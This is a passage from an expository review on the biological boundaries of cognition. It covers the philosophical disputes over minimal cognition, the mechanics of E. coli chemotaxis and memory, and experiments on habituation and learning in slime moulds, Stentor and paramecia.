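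The sensorimotor criterion has stranger results, since it counts a swimming bacterium as cognitive but not a close relative that can't swim. Sponge larvae swim, and in many species they respond to light, so a sponge might have cognition when young and lose it after settling in one place. This isn't absurd, since animals do lose abilities they no longer use, but it suggests that meeting the criterion depends more on how an organism lives than on its ancestry.

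### The dispute over "minimal cognition"

Researchers often describe the question of where cognition begins as a search for minimal cognition. The term was popularised by Randall Beer, who built computer models of simple agents with very small neural networks in the 1990s. In 1996 he defined minimally cognitive behaviour as "the simplest behavior that raises cognitively interesting issues". One of his simulated agents had an eye, an arm and a hand, and Beer listed things it might do, including responding to the shapes of objects and shifting its attention. He wanted the models to sharpen debates about cognition, not to set the minimum an organism needs to have it.

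Later writers applied the phrase to living organisms. Lyon rejects the qualifier, complaining that it treats a working function as an unfinished version of something these writers never describe. She blames early cognitive scientists for defining their subject so narrowly that anyone wanting to learn from simple organisms had to add one. Her main example is "proto-cognition", Peter Godfrey-Smith's word for what bacteria have. He argues that cognition evolved to help organisms deal with complex surroundings, including predators, and that no sharp boundary separates it from simpler biological processes.

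Those who want a threshold reply that it can mark a real change in what organisms can do. In 2020 Corcoran and colleagues proposed that true cognition requires an organism to consider possibilities detached from its present situation, as when someone compares two routes home before leaving the office. They warned that applying the word to simpler organisms could "obscure a fundamental discontinuity". Sims and Kiverstein answered that this standard would exclude some creatures that learn and remember. They proposed a much lower one, a kind of anticipation they find even in *E. coli*.

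Gough (2023), in *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*, criticizes both sides. Gough argues that Corcoran and colleagues' warning makes sense only if their definition is already correct, or if there could be no important discontinuity among creatures that all have cognition. Sims and Kiverstein worry that a demanding definition underestimates bacteria, but Gough replies that a researcher could admire what bacteria do and still have theoretical reasons to call it something other than cognition. Gough adds that Corcoran and colleagues appeal to Godfrey-Smith's theory while sharpening the boundary of proto-cognition, which Godfrey-Smith thinks is hopelessly vague and not worth sharpening.

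Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "minimal", which can refer to the minimum requirement for cognition or to a lesser version of it. Meeting a minimum requirement does not imply having a lesser version. Someone who barely passes a driving test still gets a full licence. Lyon's complaint is fair when a writer calls bacteria proto-cognitive without saying what they lack. It applies less to van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken, who specify a requirement and credit any organism that meets it with cognition. Biologists also use thresholds for some functions. For example, they distinguish gliding from powered flight without treating gliding as a defective form of it.

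Researchers could give up the word "minimal" and still study differences of degree. In a 2017 article, Lyon herself argued that bacteria vary in how flexibly they respond, depending on which signalling systems they have.

### Leaving the boundary open

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims argue that researchers should not assume either that all life has cognition or that only animals with neurons do. Requiring neurons in advance, as Lamarck's rule does, would have led biologists to dismiss the evidence of learning in slime moulds and *Stentor*. It would also have kept them from asking how such organisms store what they learn without strengthening connections between neurons.

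The opposite assumption, that every organism has cognition by definition, raises a different problem. It implies that cognition began when life did, so the main evolutionary question becomes how life began, and everything later looks like elaboration of what already existed. Researchers would also have no reason to ask whether some lineage never had a particular capacity, or had it and lost it.

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims support their advice with a comparison to research on development. Many biologists limited "true" development to five groups of multicellular organisms: animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae. Others treated their definition as revisable and extended it to single cells, which led to useful work on how bacteria acquire their shapes and how the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* builds layered communities called biofilms.

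This is good advice about what to investigate, but experiments alone cannot settle which living things are cognitive. Even if a biologist found out everything about how a sponge contracts, Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken could still disagree with Barandiaran and Moreno about whether the sponge has cognition, because they define cognition differently. Experiments help more with questions about particular capacities, such as whether a sponge responds less and less to repeated harmless disturbances. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims put those capacities at the centre of the programme.

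### Why a single definition may be out of reach

Some philosophers want a mark of the cognitive, a set of conditions that every case of cognition meets and nothing else does. Facchin (2023) argues in *Why can’t we say what cognition is* that nobody can provide one at present. He says its supporters expect it to identify the systems that have cognition, show which research traditions are worth pursuing, and determine which disciplines belong to cognitive science, so that nobody wastes money on the wrong ones.

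The everyday idea of cognition cannot settle whether all living things are cognitive, because people's intuitions conflict. In one Swiss survey, 44% of people thought robots were genuinely intelligent and 56% thought they were not. Intuition also has a poor record in science. For example, it led people to class two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, as jade.

Cognition is hard to define scientifically because cognitive science is divided into rival traditions. Classical cognitivists hold that cognition is computation, and many enactivists hold that it cannot be, so no definition can combine their views. Evidence does not settle the matter, because the traditions disagree about which findings are evidence about cognition. One scientist can describe a pattern of brain activity as a representation, while another describes the same pattern as a link in a chain of causes. Arguments seldom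 end a tradition either. Noam Chomsky's attack on behaviourism persuaded many psychologists, but some researchers are still behaviourists.

Even people within one tradition disagree. Corcoran and colleagues use the same mathematical framework as Sims and Kiverstein, active inference, which models organisms as acting to bring about the sensations they would expect if they continued to exist. Yet Corcoran and colleagues' definition of cognition excludes bacteria, while Sims and Kiverstein's includes nearly all life. Facchin allows that the traditions might merge some day, or that one might win. But anyone content to wait for that has little reason to look for a mark of the cognitive now.

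Facchin's argument depends on holding accounts of cognition to a high standard. He accepts that a looser account, such as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, could be valuable. But he denies that it would serve the purposes listed above, because it would leave a grey area that would probably include bacteria and plants.

He observes that microbiologists and plant scientists, or the philosophers who speak for them, tend to favour undemanding definitions that fit the organisms they study, while roboticists tend to favour demanding ones because they know how simple a machine can be and still get around skilfully. This should worry biogenic researchers in particular, because starting from biology may bias a definition much as starting from human beings does.

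### Mapping the disagreement

Akagi argues that anyone who proposes a mark of the cognitive is betting on what scientists will discover or decide. He would rather have an account that distinguishes the cases everyone accepts, the cases everyone rejects and the disputed cases, and explains the disputes. He offers such an account in his later article, where he proposes that a process is cognitive if it is part of a mechanism that belongs to an agent, is sensitive to the agent's circumstances and manages the agent's behaviour.

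The terms "belongs to an agent", "sensitive" and "behaviour" can each take several meanings. Akagi illustrates this with bravery. Two people may agree that a brave act is dangerous and admirable, yet disagree about whether an older woman who goes skydiving is brave, because only one of them admires it. Similarly, a researcher who thinks sensitivity requires representation may not count a plant as cognitive, while another researcher does. Bacteria that use the Earth's magnetic field to swim away from oxygen are a disputed case. Human face recognition counts as cognition under every meaning Akagi considers, while a rock warming in the sun never does.

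The scheme fits some of the biological positions better than others. Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken are easy to place because they take a strict view of what counts as behaviour. Barandiaran and Moreno fit only if "agent" has a special meaning that requires a self-maintaining nervous system. Maturana and Varela hardly fit, because they identify cognition with the whole process of living and not with a mechanism that manages behaviour.

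Facchin points out that such a map does not tell us which systems have cognition or which research to pursue. Akagi agrees, since he set out to describe the dispute. A map can still keep people from misunderstanding each other. For example, it could show that two botanists who disagree about *Lavatera* accept the same measurements and differ only over whether turning towards the sun is behaviour.

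### The promise of a general theory

In 2006, Lyon argued for the biogenic approach on the grounds that biology offers the "most productive route to a general understanding" of the principles of cognition. Biogenic researchers disagree about where cognition begins, which makes that understanding harder to reach and weakens any criticism they make of the human-centred tradition for the same disagreement.

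The disagreement is less of a problem for research on particular capacities. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, notes that researchers increasingly apply the methods of cognitive science to plants, bacteria and slime moulds without an agreed account of what cognition is.

Discoveries about separate capacities would amount to a general theory of cognition only if the capacities belonged together, perhaps because they share mechanisms or because an organism cannot have one without the others. If memory, valence and decision making turned out to be unrelated capacities that are each useful to many organisms, biologists could have a good theory of each and not need a theory of cognition. *E. coli* is a good organism in which to look for connections between these capacities, because scientists know in unusual detail how its chemistry produces its behaviour.

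## How a swimming bacterium senses, remembers and chooses

*E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line, called a run, for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and then sets off in a random new direction. It cannot steer, so it moves towards sugar by delaying its next tumble while conditions are improving. Biologists call movement towards or away from chemicals chemotaxis.

When an *E. coli* cell swims towards more of an attractant, its runs get longer, while runs in the opposite direction keep about their usual length (Segall, 1985, *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli Studied Using Iontophoretic Stimulation*). This difference is enough to bring the cell to the attractant. Suppose a cell swims back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.2 seconds towards the attractant and 1 second away from it. Each pair of runs, with two tumbles of 0.1 seconds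 each, takes 2.4 seconds and brings the cell 4 micrometres closer. The cell therefore advances at about 1.7 micrometres a second, less than a tenth of its swimming speed.

The cell has to keep checking its progress because it can't hold a course. It is only about two micrometres long, and collisions with water molecules constantly turn it aside. According to the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis*, if the cell's motors stopped, the water would stop it within a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of a typical atom.

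### From receptor to motor

*E. coli* senses its surroundings with five kinds of receptor protein. According to *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, the most plentiful include Tar and Tsr, which detect the amino acids aspartate and serine, respectively. Lyon puts the total at more than 10,000 receptors per cell. Many sit in large clusters, typically at one end of the cell, and some researchers have called these clusters a "nanobrain".

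The receptors control CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins). When active, CheA passes phosphate to a small protein called CheY. The phosphate-carrying form, CheY-P, diffuses through the cell to the motors that turn the flagella, the long helical filaments the cell swims with. While the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward. CheY-P makes a motor more likely to turn clockwise, which breaks up the bundle and makes the cell tumble.

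When aspartate binds to its receptors, CheA becomes less active, the cell makes less CheY-P, and the next tumble comes later. Repellents have the opposite effect. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate from CheY-P, so old signals soon disappear. Segall found that the motor responds 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after a chemical reaches the cell.

With this mechanism alone, a cell would make long runs wherever attractant was plentiful, even if it was swimming the wrong way. It also needs a record of recent conditions. Two enzymes keep that record by changing the receptors. CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups, and CheB removes them. Methyl groups make the receptors activate CheA more strongly, which offsets the effect of an attractant. Methylation changes only after a delay (*Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*). CheA's activity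 therefore depends both on what is bound to the receptors now and on their methylation, which reflects the last few seconds.

### Comparison over time

A bacterium might instead compare the concentrations at its two ends. *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Macnab and Koshland, 1972) shows that this would be hard. In a gradient that falls off over 20 millimetres, the concentration differs by only 1 part in 10,000 between the ends of a two-micrometre cell. Bacteria respond to concentrations so low that a small volume at one end would contain only about 60 molecules of attractant, and chance alone would make that number vary by about 8.

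They tested the two possibilities on *Salmonella typhimurium*, a relative of *E. coli* that swims in much the same way. They took bacteria from a uniform solution of serine and mixed them into a solution with a different concentration within about 0.2 seconds. After mixing, there was no gradient along the cell's body, so a bacterium that compared its two ends would swim normally, while one that compared the present with the past would behave as if it were in a gradient.

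The bacteria behaved as if they were in a gradient. When the serine concentration rose from zero to 0.76 millimolar, they swam unusually smoothly, and after some increases they took up to five minutes to return to normal. When it fell from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled frequently and swam erratically, then recovered within 12 seconds. Mixing without changing the serine concentration had no effect, so turbulence was not the cause. Two observers who did not know how the serine had changed each identified all 15 test cases correctly.

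This is strong evidence that bacteria compare concentrations over time, but it doesn't show how far back they normally compare. Macnab and Koshland illustrated the advantage of comparing over time by supposing that a cell's memory lasts a minute. The cell could then compare places about 1,000 body lengths apart, where the concentration would differ by roughly 1 part in 10.

### The length of the memory

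The memory turned out to be much shorter. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured it in *E. coli* cells tethered to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor turned the cell's body instead of the flagellum. They released chemicals from a fine pipette and watched which way the cell rotated. In earlier experiments for Segall's thesis, a brief pulse of attractant made the motor turn anticlockwise more of the time than usual, then less, before it returned to normal within five seconds.

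Segall, Block and Berg used cells' responses to pulses, steps, ramps and waves of attractant to calculate how much each moment of the past affects tumbling. Roughly, the cell averages the share of its receptors with attractant bound over the last second and subtracts the average for the three seconds before. If the share climbs through 50, 51, 52 and 53% in successive seconds, the result is 53 − 51 = 2, and the next tumble comes later. If the share stays at 80%, the result is zero, and the cell tumbles at its usual rate even though there is plenty of attractant around it.

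Mutants with defective CheR and CheB weighted the last second much as normal cells do, but did not compare it with the seconds before. After a small step in concentration, they failed to adapt for up to 12 seconds. They could still sense the attractant, which is good evidence that methylation supplies the memory and not the sensing. Mutants without working CheZ had the opposite defect and gave weight to times at least 40 seconds back.

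A four-second memory is long enough to be useful. In that time, a cell swimming straight at 30 micrometres a second would cover 60 body lengths, and the concentration in Macnab and Koshland's gradient would change by about 1 part in 170, some 60 times the difference between the cell's two ends. A much longer memory might not help, because the cell would usually have tumbled several times since, and the older information would have little to do with its present direction.

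### A model of adaptation

Biologists call the return to normal behaviour after a change adaptation, and a very simple model captures how it works. Let *a* be the activity of the receptors and their kinase, from 0 to 1, and let *m* be the level of methylation. In the model, CheR adds methyl groups to inactive receptors at a rate *k*_R, and CheB removes them from active ones at a rate *k*_B:

d*m*/d*t* = *k*_R(1 − *a*) − *k*_B*a*

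Methylation stops changing when the two terms are equal, at *a* = *k*_R/(*k*_R + *k*_B). With *k*_R = 1 and *k*_B = 2, the resting activity is 1/3. The table shows a cell through a rise in attractant and a later fall, using invented values for the activity in between.

| Moment | Activity *a* | Methyl groups added, 1 − *a* | Methyl groups removed, 2*a* | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
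| Just after attractant rises | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.70 |
| Partly adapted | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Fully adapted | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Just after attractant falls | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 | −0.80 |

Methylation rises while activity is below 1/3, and the extra methyl groups push activity back up. The concentration of attractant does not appear in the equation, so activity returns to the same value whatever the concentration. Only the methylation level differs, and it is higher in a stronger solution. The cell still adapts completely if the amounts of the enzymes change. With twice as much CheR, for example, its resting activity would be 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2 and it would tumble more often.

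Adaptation lets the cell keep responding as it climbs a gradient. If activity stayed low after every improvement, it would soon be close to zero, and further improvements could hardly lower it. Because activity returns to 1/3, the cell can respond to the next change in either direction. Consistent with this, Macnab and Koshland's bacteria swam normally at steady serine concentrations between zero and 1 millimolar. The speed of adaptation also sets the length of the memory. *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli* says that a cell that adapts quickly soon "forgets" a stimulus.

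The model partly explains why cells recover sooner from a loss of attractant than from a gain. Methylation can rise at a rate of at most 1, when no receptors are active, but it can fall at a rate of 2, when all of them are. The difference is far larger in real cells, which, according to Segall, take five to ten minutes to adapt to a large addition of attractant and less than 20 seconds to adapt to its removal. One likely reason is that active CheA also passes phosphate to CheB, which then works faster. The model omits this, and it sets no upper limit on methylation, whereas a real receptor has only four or five sites for methyl groups.

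### How much the cell finds out

Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued in 1977 that bacteria sense chemicals about as accurately as physics allows, given that molecules reach the cell at random. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues tested this in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024). They held cells still, changed the aspartate around them in small steps, and tracked CheA activity in single cells using fluorescent labels on CheY and CheZ. At one typical concentration, the cells adapted with a time constant of 7.4 seconds. CheA activity also drifted up and down over about nine seconds when the aspartate level was constant.

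They then compared the information that arriving molecules carry about whether the concentration is rising or falling with the amount that shows up in the activity of CheA. *E. coli* captured at most about 1.4% of the available information in very shallow gradients, and about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered. The same group had earlier estimated that a typical cell gets about 0.01 bits a second in a gradient a centimetre long. A one-second run therefore gives the cell about a hundredth of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question with even odds.

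*Nature Physics* published the study in January 2026 as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*. In the commentary *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, Endres (2026) reports that a simulated cell that used all the available information climbed only a few times faster. He cautions that the study relies mainly on information theory and that researchers still need detailed simulations of the cell's biochemistry. In a later article, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), he argues that the run-and-tumble strategy itself makes the bacterium robust, because noise averages out over time.

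Mattingly and colleagues suggest reasons why the cell might do no better. The cell has to work across a wide range of concentrations, more accurate sensing may take more energy than it is worth, and it may often meet steeper gradients, where a poor sensor is good enough. *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) gives some support to the last suggestion. It estimates that the sensory side of the pathway carries up to 0.04 bits about the cell's direction in weak gradients but about 0.4 bits in a steep one, and it suggests that the motor side is tuned to the higher figure.

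These results count against describing the bacterium as a superb measuring instrument, but not against the biogenic argument, which requires only that information helps an organism survive. Even imprecise information helped Sowinski and colleagues' simulated forager survive.

### Attractant and repellent together

In 1974 Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractant and a repellent at the same time. The bacteria approached or avoided the mixture depending on which chemical was present in the more effective concentration. Adler and Tso concluded that the cell must combine the opposing signals before they reach the flagella. They called this "decision"-making in their title, and the quotation marks are theirs. Lyon cites the experiment as early evidence that bacteria assess mixtures non-linearly.

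Attractants lower the activity of CheA, repellents raise it, and all the receptors act through the same CheY. Some receptors detect both kinds of chemical. Tsr, for example, responds to the attractant serine and to the repellents leucine and indole. If serine alone would lower activity from 0.33 to 0.2, and leucine alone would raise it to 0.4, the two together should leave it somewhat below 0.33, and the cell should delay its tumbles a little.

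A chemical's valence here is just whether it raises or lowers CheA's activity. A cell can therefore swim towards something that won't feed it, because bacteria, as Segall notes, respond to attractant-like substances they cannot metabolise. Lyon defines valence relative to the organism's present state. The receptor Aer fits that definition better than Tar or Tsr because it guides the cell towards oxygen by monitoring the cell's own electron transport chain, which supplies much of its energy.

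### Anticipation over generations

When a mammal swallows *E. coli*, the bacterium first warms to 37°C and later runs short of oxygen. It could save time by preparing for the lack of oxygen as soon as it gets warm. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, tested whether it does. They varied temperature and oxygen separately and measured gene activity across the genome.

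Warming the bacteria from 25°C to 37°C turned down many of the same genes as removing their oxygen, including genes for using oxygen, even though oxygen was still plentiful. Across the genome, the responses to warming and oxygen loss had a correlation of 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match. The response to oxygen loss had a correlation of only −0.06 with the response to ultraviolet light and 0.11 with the response to osmotic stress, so the bacteria were not reacting to every disturbance in the same way. When Tagkopoulos and colleagues bred *E. coli* in an environment where warmth no longer predicted a loss of oxygen, the link between the two responses soon weakened.

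In 2009, Mitchell and colleagues found a similar link between two sugars. In the gut, *E. coli* usually meets lactose before maltose. As Lyon describes the study, lactose makes the bacterium start switching on its genes for digesting maltose before maltose arrives, but maltose does not prepare it for lactose. The team then grew the bacteria for 500 generations in conditions where maltose did not follow lactose. The descendants could still digest maltose, but lactose no longer made them prepare for it.

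Tagkopoulos and colleagues call their result "a true associative learning paradigm". In ordinary associative learning, an animal links two events because it has experienced them together, as Pavlov's dogs linked a signal with food. *E. coli* inherits its link, so a cell that has never met maltose can still prepare for it when it meets lactose. The link disappeared in the laboratory because descendants without it took over the population. Even at one division every 20 minutes, 500 generations take about a week. To show that a single cell can learn such a link, someone would have to expose it repeatedly to lactose without maltose and find that it stopped preparing. Lyon calls the conditioning epigenetic and leaves open whether it is genuine conditioning, though natural selection seems enough to explain it.

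Lyon describes another experiment that comes closer to learning within a lifetime. Hoffer and colleagues (2001) kept *E. coli* short of phosphate for 45 minutes, gave it plenty for an hour, and then made phosphate scarce again. These bacteria began making a phosphate-scavenging enzyme sooner than bacteria that had not been through the first shortage. The first shortage had probably left them with extra copies of the proteins that detect low phosphate. The faster response came from the recent experience of the bacteria or their parent cells and required no mutation.

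Some bacteria also prepare for overcrowding. Three species of *Burkholderia* release signalling molecules that build up as the population grows. In response, the cells make oxalate, which neutralises the ammonia that a crowded population produces. Mutants without the signalling system made about as much ammonia but not the oxalate, and their populations crashed. Here too, each cell inherits the response.

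### The toolkit in plain chemistry

The table matches these results to the eight items of Lyon's toolkit and adds the description that a sceptic would prefer.

| Toolkit item | What the bacteria do | Mechanistic description |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Respond to an attractant within 0.2 seconds | Molecules bind to receptors and change the activity of CheA |
| Valence | Approach serine and avoid leucine | Serine lowers CheA's activity and leucine raises it |
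| Behaviour | Run and tumble | CheY-P makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise |
| Memory | Compare the last second with the three before it | Methylation changes more slowly than binding |
| Learning | Respond sooner to a second phosphate shortage | Proteins made during the first shortage are still there |
| Anticipation | Prepare for maltose on meeting lactose | Selection has linked the control of two sets of genes |
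| Decision making | Approach or avoid a mixture | All the receptors act through the same CheY |
| Communication | *Burkholderia* cells prepare together for crowding | A molecule that builds up in dense populations switches genes on |

In *E. coli*, sensing, valence and decision making all depend on the activity of CheA, and memory works by resetting that activity. A general theory of cognition would need connections like these between capacities. But phosphate learning and the preparation for maltose depend on switching genes on and off, and the best example of communication comes from other bacteria, so the toolkit is not a single system in *E. coli*. The mutants without CheR and CheB also show that a cell can lose its short-term memory and still sense.

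Someone like Fred Adams, who regards bacterial behaviour as hardwired, can describe chemotaxis without any of the words in the left-hand column. Attractant binds to the receptors and makes CheA less active, so less CheY-P reaches the motors and they turn anticlockwise for longer. CheR and CheB then alter the receptors until CheA returns to its resting activity. This description covers everything a cell does in Macnab and Koshland's mixing chamber and predicts what the mutants do. Macnab and Koshland put "memory" in quotation marks, and left open whether the likeness to nervous systems was purely formal or extended to the mechanisms.

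## Experiments on learning without neurons

A bacterium that prepares for maltose has inherited that response, so it doesn't show that a single cell can learn. An experimenter would have to give an individual some experience and find that it behaves differently afterwards. Researchers have tried this with slime moulds, plants, human cells grown in dishes, and ciliates, single-celled organisms that swim and feed with tiny beating hairs. They have good evidence for the simplest kind of learning and much weaker evidence for the kind Pavlov studied in dogs.

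### What an experiment has to rule out

In habituation, the response to a harmless, repeated stimulus weakens. People who move next to a railway, for example, soon sleep through the trains. In sensitisation, responses grow stronger after an experience, usually an unpleasant one. Someone who has just heard an explosion may jump when a door closes. Associative learning links two events. *Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees* distinguishes Pavlovian conditioning, in which one event comes to signal another, from operant conditioning, in which an animal links its own action, such as pressing a lever, with the outcome.

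A fading response is weak evidence of habituation, because a tired or injured organism also responds less. Experimenters therefore let the organism rest and check that the response returns. This rules out lasting damage but not fatigue, which also wears off with rest. To rule out fatigue, they present a new stimulus that normally triggers the same response. If the organism responds at full strength, it was still able to move. Neither check rules out a change confined to the receptors for the original stimulus.

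Experiments on associative learning need a further control. If an animal hears a tone before each of several electric shocks and starts to flinch at the tone, it may have linked the two, or the shocks may have made it flinch at everything. An unpaired control group gets the same tones and shocks, but at separate times. If only the paired group flinches at the tone, it has probably learned the link. In *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations*, the paired group of fruit-fly larvae smelled an odour while crawling over bitter quinine, and the unpaired group smelled it on a plain dish.

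### A slime mould gets used to quinine

In the best-known experiment on habituation without neurons, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (*Habituation in non-neural organisms*, 2016) made the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* cross a short bridge of jelly every day to reach a patch of oats. The bridge was plain for 200 slime moulds, contained quinine for 140, and contained caffeine for 70. Both chemicals repel the slime mould, but the doses were too low to harm it.

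On the first day, slime moulds given a plain bridge took about an hour to enter it and another hour to cross. Those given a bridge with quinine took two and a half hours to enter and four hours to cross, stretching out only a thin arm. Those given a bridge with caffeine took almost five hours to enter but then crossed at normal speed. Over the next few days both repellent groups hesitated less, and the quinine group eventually crossed twice as fast. On the sixth day both groups still showed some aversion to their usual repellent, but much less than slime moulds new to it.

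Boisseau and colleagues then applied both controls. Slime moulds that had grown used to quinine avoided caffeine as strongly as those with no earlier exposure, and those used to caffeine still avoided quinine just as strongly, so fatigue alone did not explain the change. After two days of plain bridges, the quinine group was as averse to quinine as on the first day, while the caffeine group had regained only part of its aversion to caffeine.

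The samples were large, and other researchers have since repeated the quinine result. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium* reports habituation after four days of training. The behaviour is therefore well established, but how the cell produces it remains an open question.

### Memory as absorbed salt

Slime moulds may remember salt by absorbing it. Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, fed slime moulds salty oats for six days, after which they crossed a salty bridge without hesitation. They contained about ten times as much sodium as untrained ones, according to *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them*, an account from CNRS, the French national research centre. The more sodium a slime mould contained, the less it avoided salt. Once back on plain food, the slime moulds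 got rid of most of the sodium over a few days, the same period in which earlier work had shown that the aversion returns.

*Physarum* can dry out into a dormant crust and revive months later. Boussard and colleagues let trained slime moulds dry out on salty paper, stored them for a month, and revived them. Within a day, 94 of 100 crossed a salty bridge, compared with 54 of 98 untrained ones. The sodium had stayed in the cell throughout dormancy.

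The researchers also put drops of salt water directly on untrained slime moulds. Two hours later, the drops had soaked in and the slime moulds behaved like those trained for six days. Since a single dose was enough to produce it, the effect looks more like acclimatisation than learning. A habitual drinker's tolerance for alcohol also develops with exposure, is fairly specific and fades with abstinence, but we would not normally describe it as learning by the liver.

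The salt a slime mould absorbs can count as a memory, since every memory has to be stored in some physical form. The salt stays in the cell, changes how the slime mould behaves later, and disappears when it "forgets", which is enough for memory in Lyon's broad sense. But the slime mould seems to keep some of the stimulus itself, whereas an animal that has habituated to a sound keeps only a trace of having heard it.

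Absorption may not fully explain the learned behaviour either. In the repeat of the quinine experiment, the slime mould's network of tubes changed from a branching tree to a mesh during training. Disrupting or redirecting the network changed the learned behaviour, which should not have happened if the absorbed chemical alone were responsible. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (2026) still describes the mechanism as inadequately explored.

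### Passing habituation on by fusion

When two genetically identical slime moulds meet, they merge into one cell. In *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) used this to test whether a trained slime mould could pass on its habituation to salt. They merged 2,190 trained slime moulds with 2,190 untrained ones in groups of two to four, in 19 combinations, and had each merged cell cross a salty bridge.

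Any group with at least one trained member crossed faster than groups with none. Crossing time fell as the share of trained members rose to about 40%, at which point the merged cell needed roughly 47% less time than an untrained one. A higher share made no further difference. The arm that reached the food first came from an untrained member 72% of the time.

Reid objects that the untrained slime mould has not acquired anything from another individual, because after fusion there is only one individual with thoroughly mixed contents. Vogel and Dussutour partly answer this with a separate experiment in which they let pairs fuse and then cut them apart. Untrained partners separated after one hour still avoided salt, but those separated after three hours behaved as if they had been trained. They had therefore acquired something from the trained partner, though it may just have been a share of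 the salt.

Vogel and Dussutour argue that the levelling off at 40% rules out simple dilution. It rules out an effect that shrinks in proportion as the cells mix. But if a slime mould needs only a certain amount of salt inside it to tolerate the bridge, the effect would also level off once the merged cell had enough.

Salt has also produced the opposite result. Reid describes a later study by Smith-Ferguson and colleagues in which slime moulds became more likely to avoid salt after encountering it repeatedly, which looks like sensitisation. The researchers suggested that the results differed because more salt had built up in their slime moulds, and because earlier work had used long exposure instead of repeated exposure. The second reason does not explain Vogel and Dussutour's result, because their slime moulds crossed a fresh salty bridge every day. Dose is the more promising explanation,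 but testing it would require varying the dose and the schedule separately.

### Keeping time

*Physarum* can also prepare for regular events. In an experiment that Reid describes, Saigusa and colleagues exposed slime moulds to short spells of cold, dry air, which slows them down, at regular intervals, for instance once an hour. After three spells, the slime moulds slowed down when the fourth was due, even though the air stayed warm and moist. They stopped doing so when no more cold spells came, but a single cold spell six hours later restarted the periodic slowing.

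The slime mould pulses constantly as its contents flow back and forth, and it might use these pulses to keep time, though nobody has tested this. The result is impressive because the cell adjusted to a rhythm that the experimenters chose. Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, extended this work to a much smaller single-celled organism.

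### Two species of *Stentor*

*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped ciliate about a millimetre long that anchors itself at the bottom of ponds and filters food from the water. A tap on its dish makes it contract into a ball. It can't feed while contracted, so it benefits from ignoring taps that turn out to be harmless, and after enough of them it stops contracting. It still contracts at a stronger tap, which shows that it hasn't lost the ability to contract.

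Wallace Marshall's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, built a machine to deliver taps of constant force and followed individual cells. Earlier studies had suggested that a cell's response fades gradually. Marshall's group found that each cell switches in a single step from a high chance of contracting to a low one. The gradual decline came from averaging cells that switched at different times. If ten cells each contract in response to 90% of taps before switching and 10% afterwards, and one cell switches after each tap, the group average falls from 90% to 82%, then 74%, and so on.

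In 1969 Wood reported that *Stentor* habituates faster the second time, even after it has recovered from the first. A later experiment confirmed this with 1,200 cells. Each cell received 60 taps, rested for one to five hours, and then received 60 more. Tiredness doesn't easily explain the result, because a rested cell would habituate no faster than it did the first time. The cell seems to keep a slow-fading trace of the earlier taps after a faster-fading one has gone. Animals show the same effect, and it makes *Stentor coeruleus* the best case of habituation in a single cell.

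In 1906 Jennings reported that a related species, *Stentor roeselii*, tries a series of responses to escape an irritant. It bends away, then reverses the beating of its hairs, then contracts, and finally lets go and swims off. Many psychologists stopped believing this after later experimenters failed to reproduce it, but those experimenters had used *Stentor coeruleus*, which swims away more readily.

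In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena repeated the experiment with the right species, using a jet of plastic beads as the irritant. They confirmed the order of responses, although individual cells varied a lot and often skipped steps. Once a cell had begun contracting, its choice between contracting again and letting go was about as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. Williams brought the work to a wider audience in *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions*.

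Dexter and his co-authors distinguish this behaviour from both habituation and conditioning. The cell's next response depends on what it has already tried, so it must retain something for a short time. But they did not show that one episode changes how the cell responds to later ones, which would be evidence of learning. Sims also objected that *Stentor roeselii* does not encounter plastic beads in its natural habitat.

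### Gelber's paramecia

Researchers have disagreed for most of a century about whether single cells can also learn associations. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria, which paramecia eat, into a dish of *Paramecium aurelia*. When she then lowered a clean wire, the trained paramecia gathered around it, but untrained ones did not.

Donald Jensen objected that bacteria had probably come off the wire during training. The paramecia could then have gathered where the food was without learning anything about the wire. Gelber answered him in *Science* in 1957 and ran further controls, but most psychologists sided with Jensen.

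Gershman, Balbi and colleagues argue in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021) that the criticisms of these experiments are open to reinterpretation and that psychologists forgot Gelber largely because her results contradicted what they already believed. Gershman says in The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn?* that the criticism stuck "because it fit with people's predisposition".

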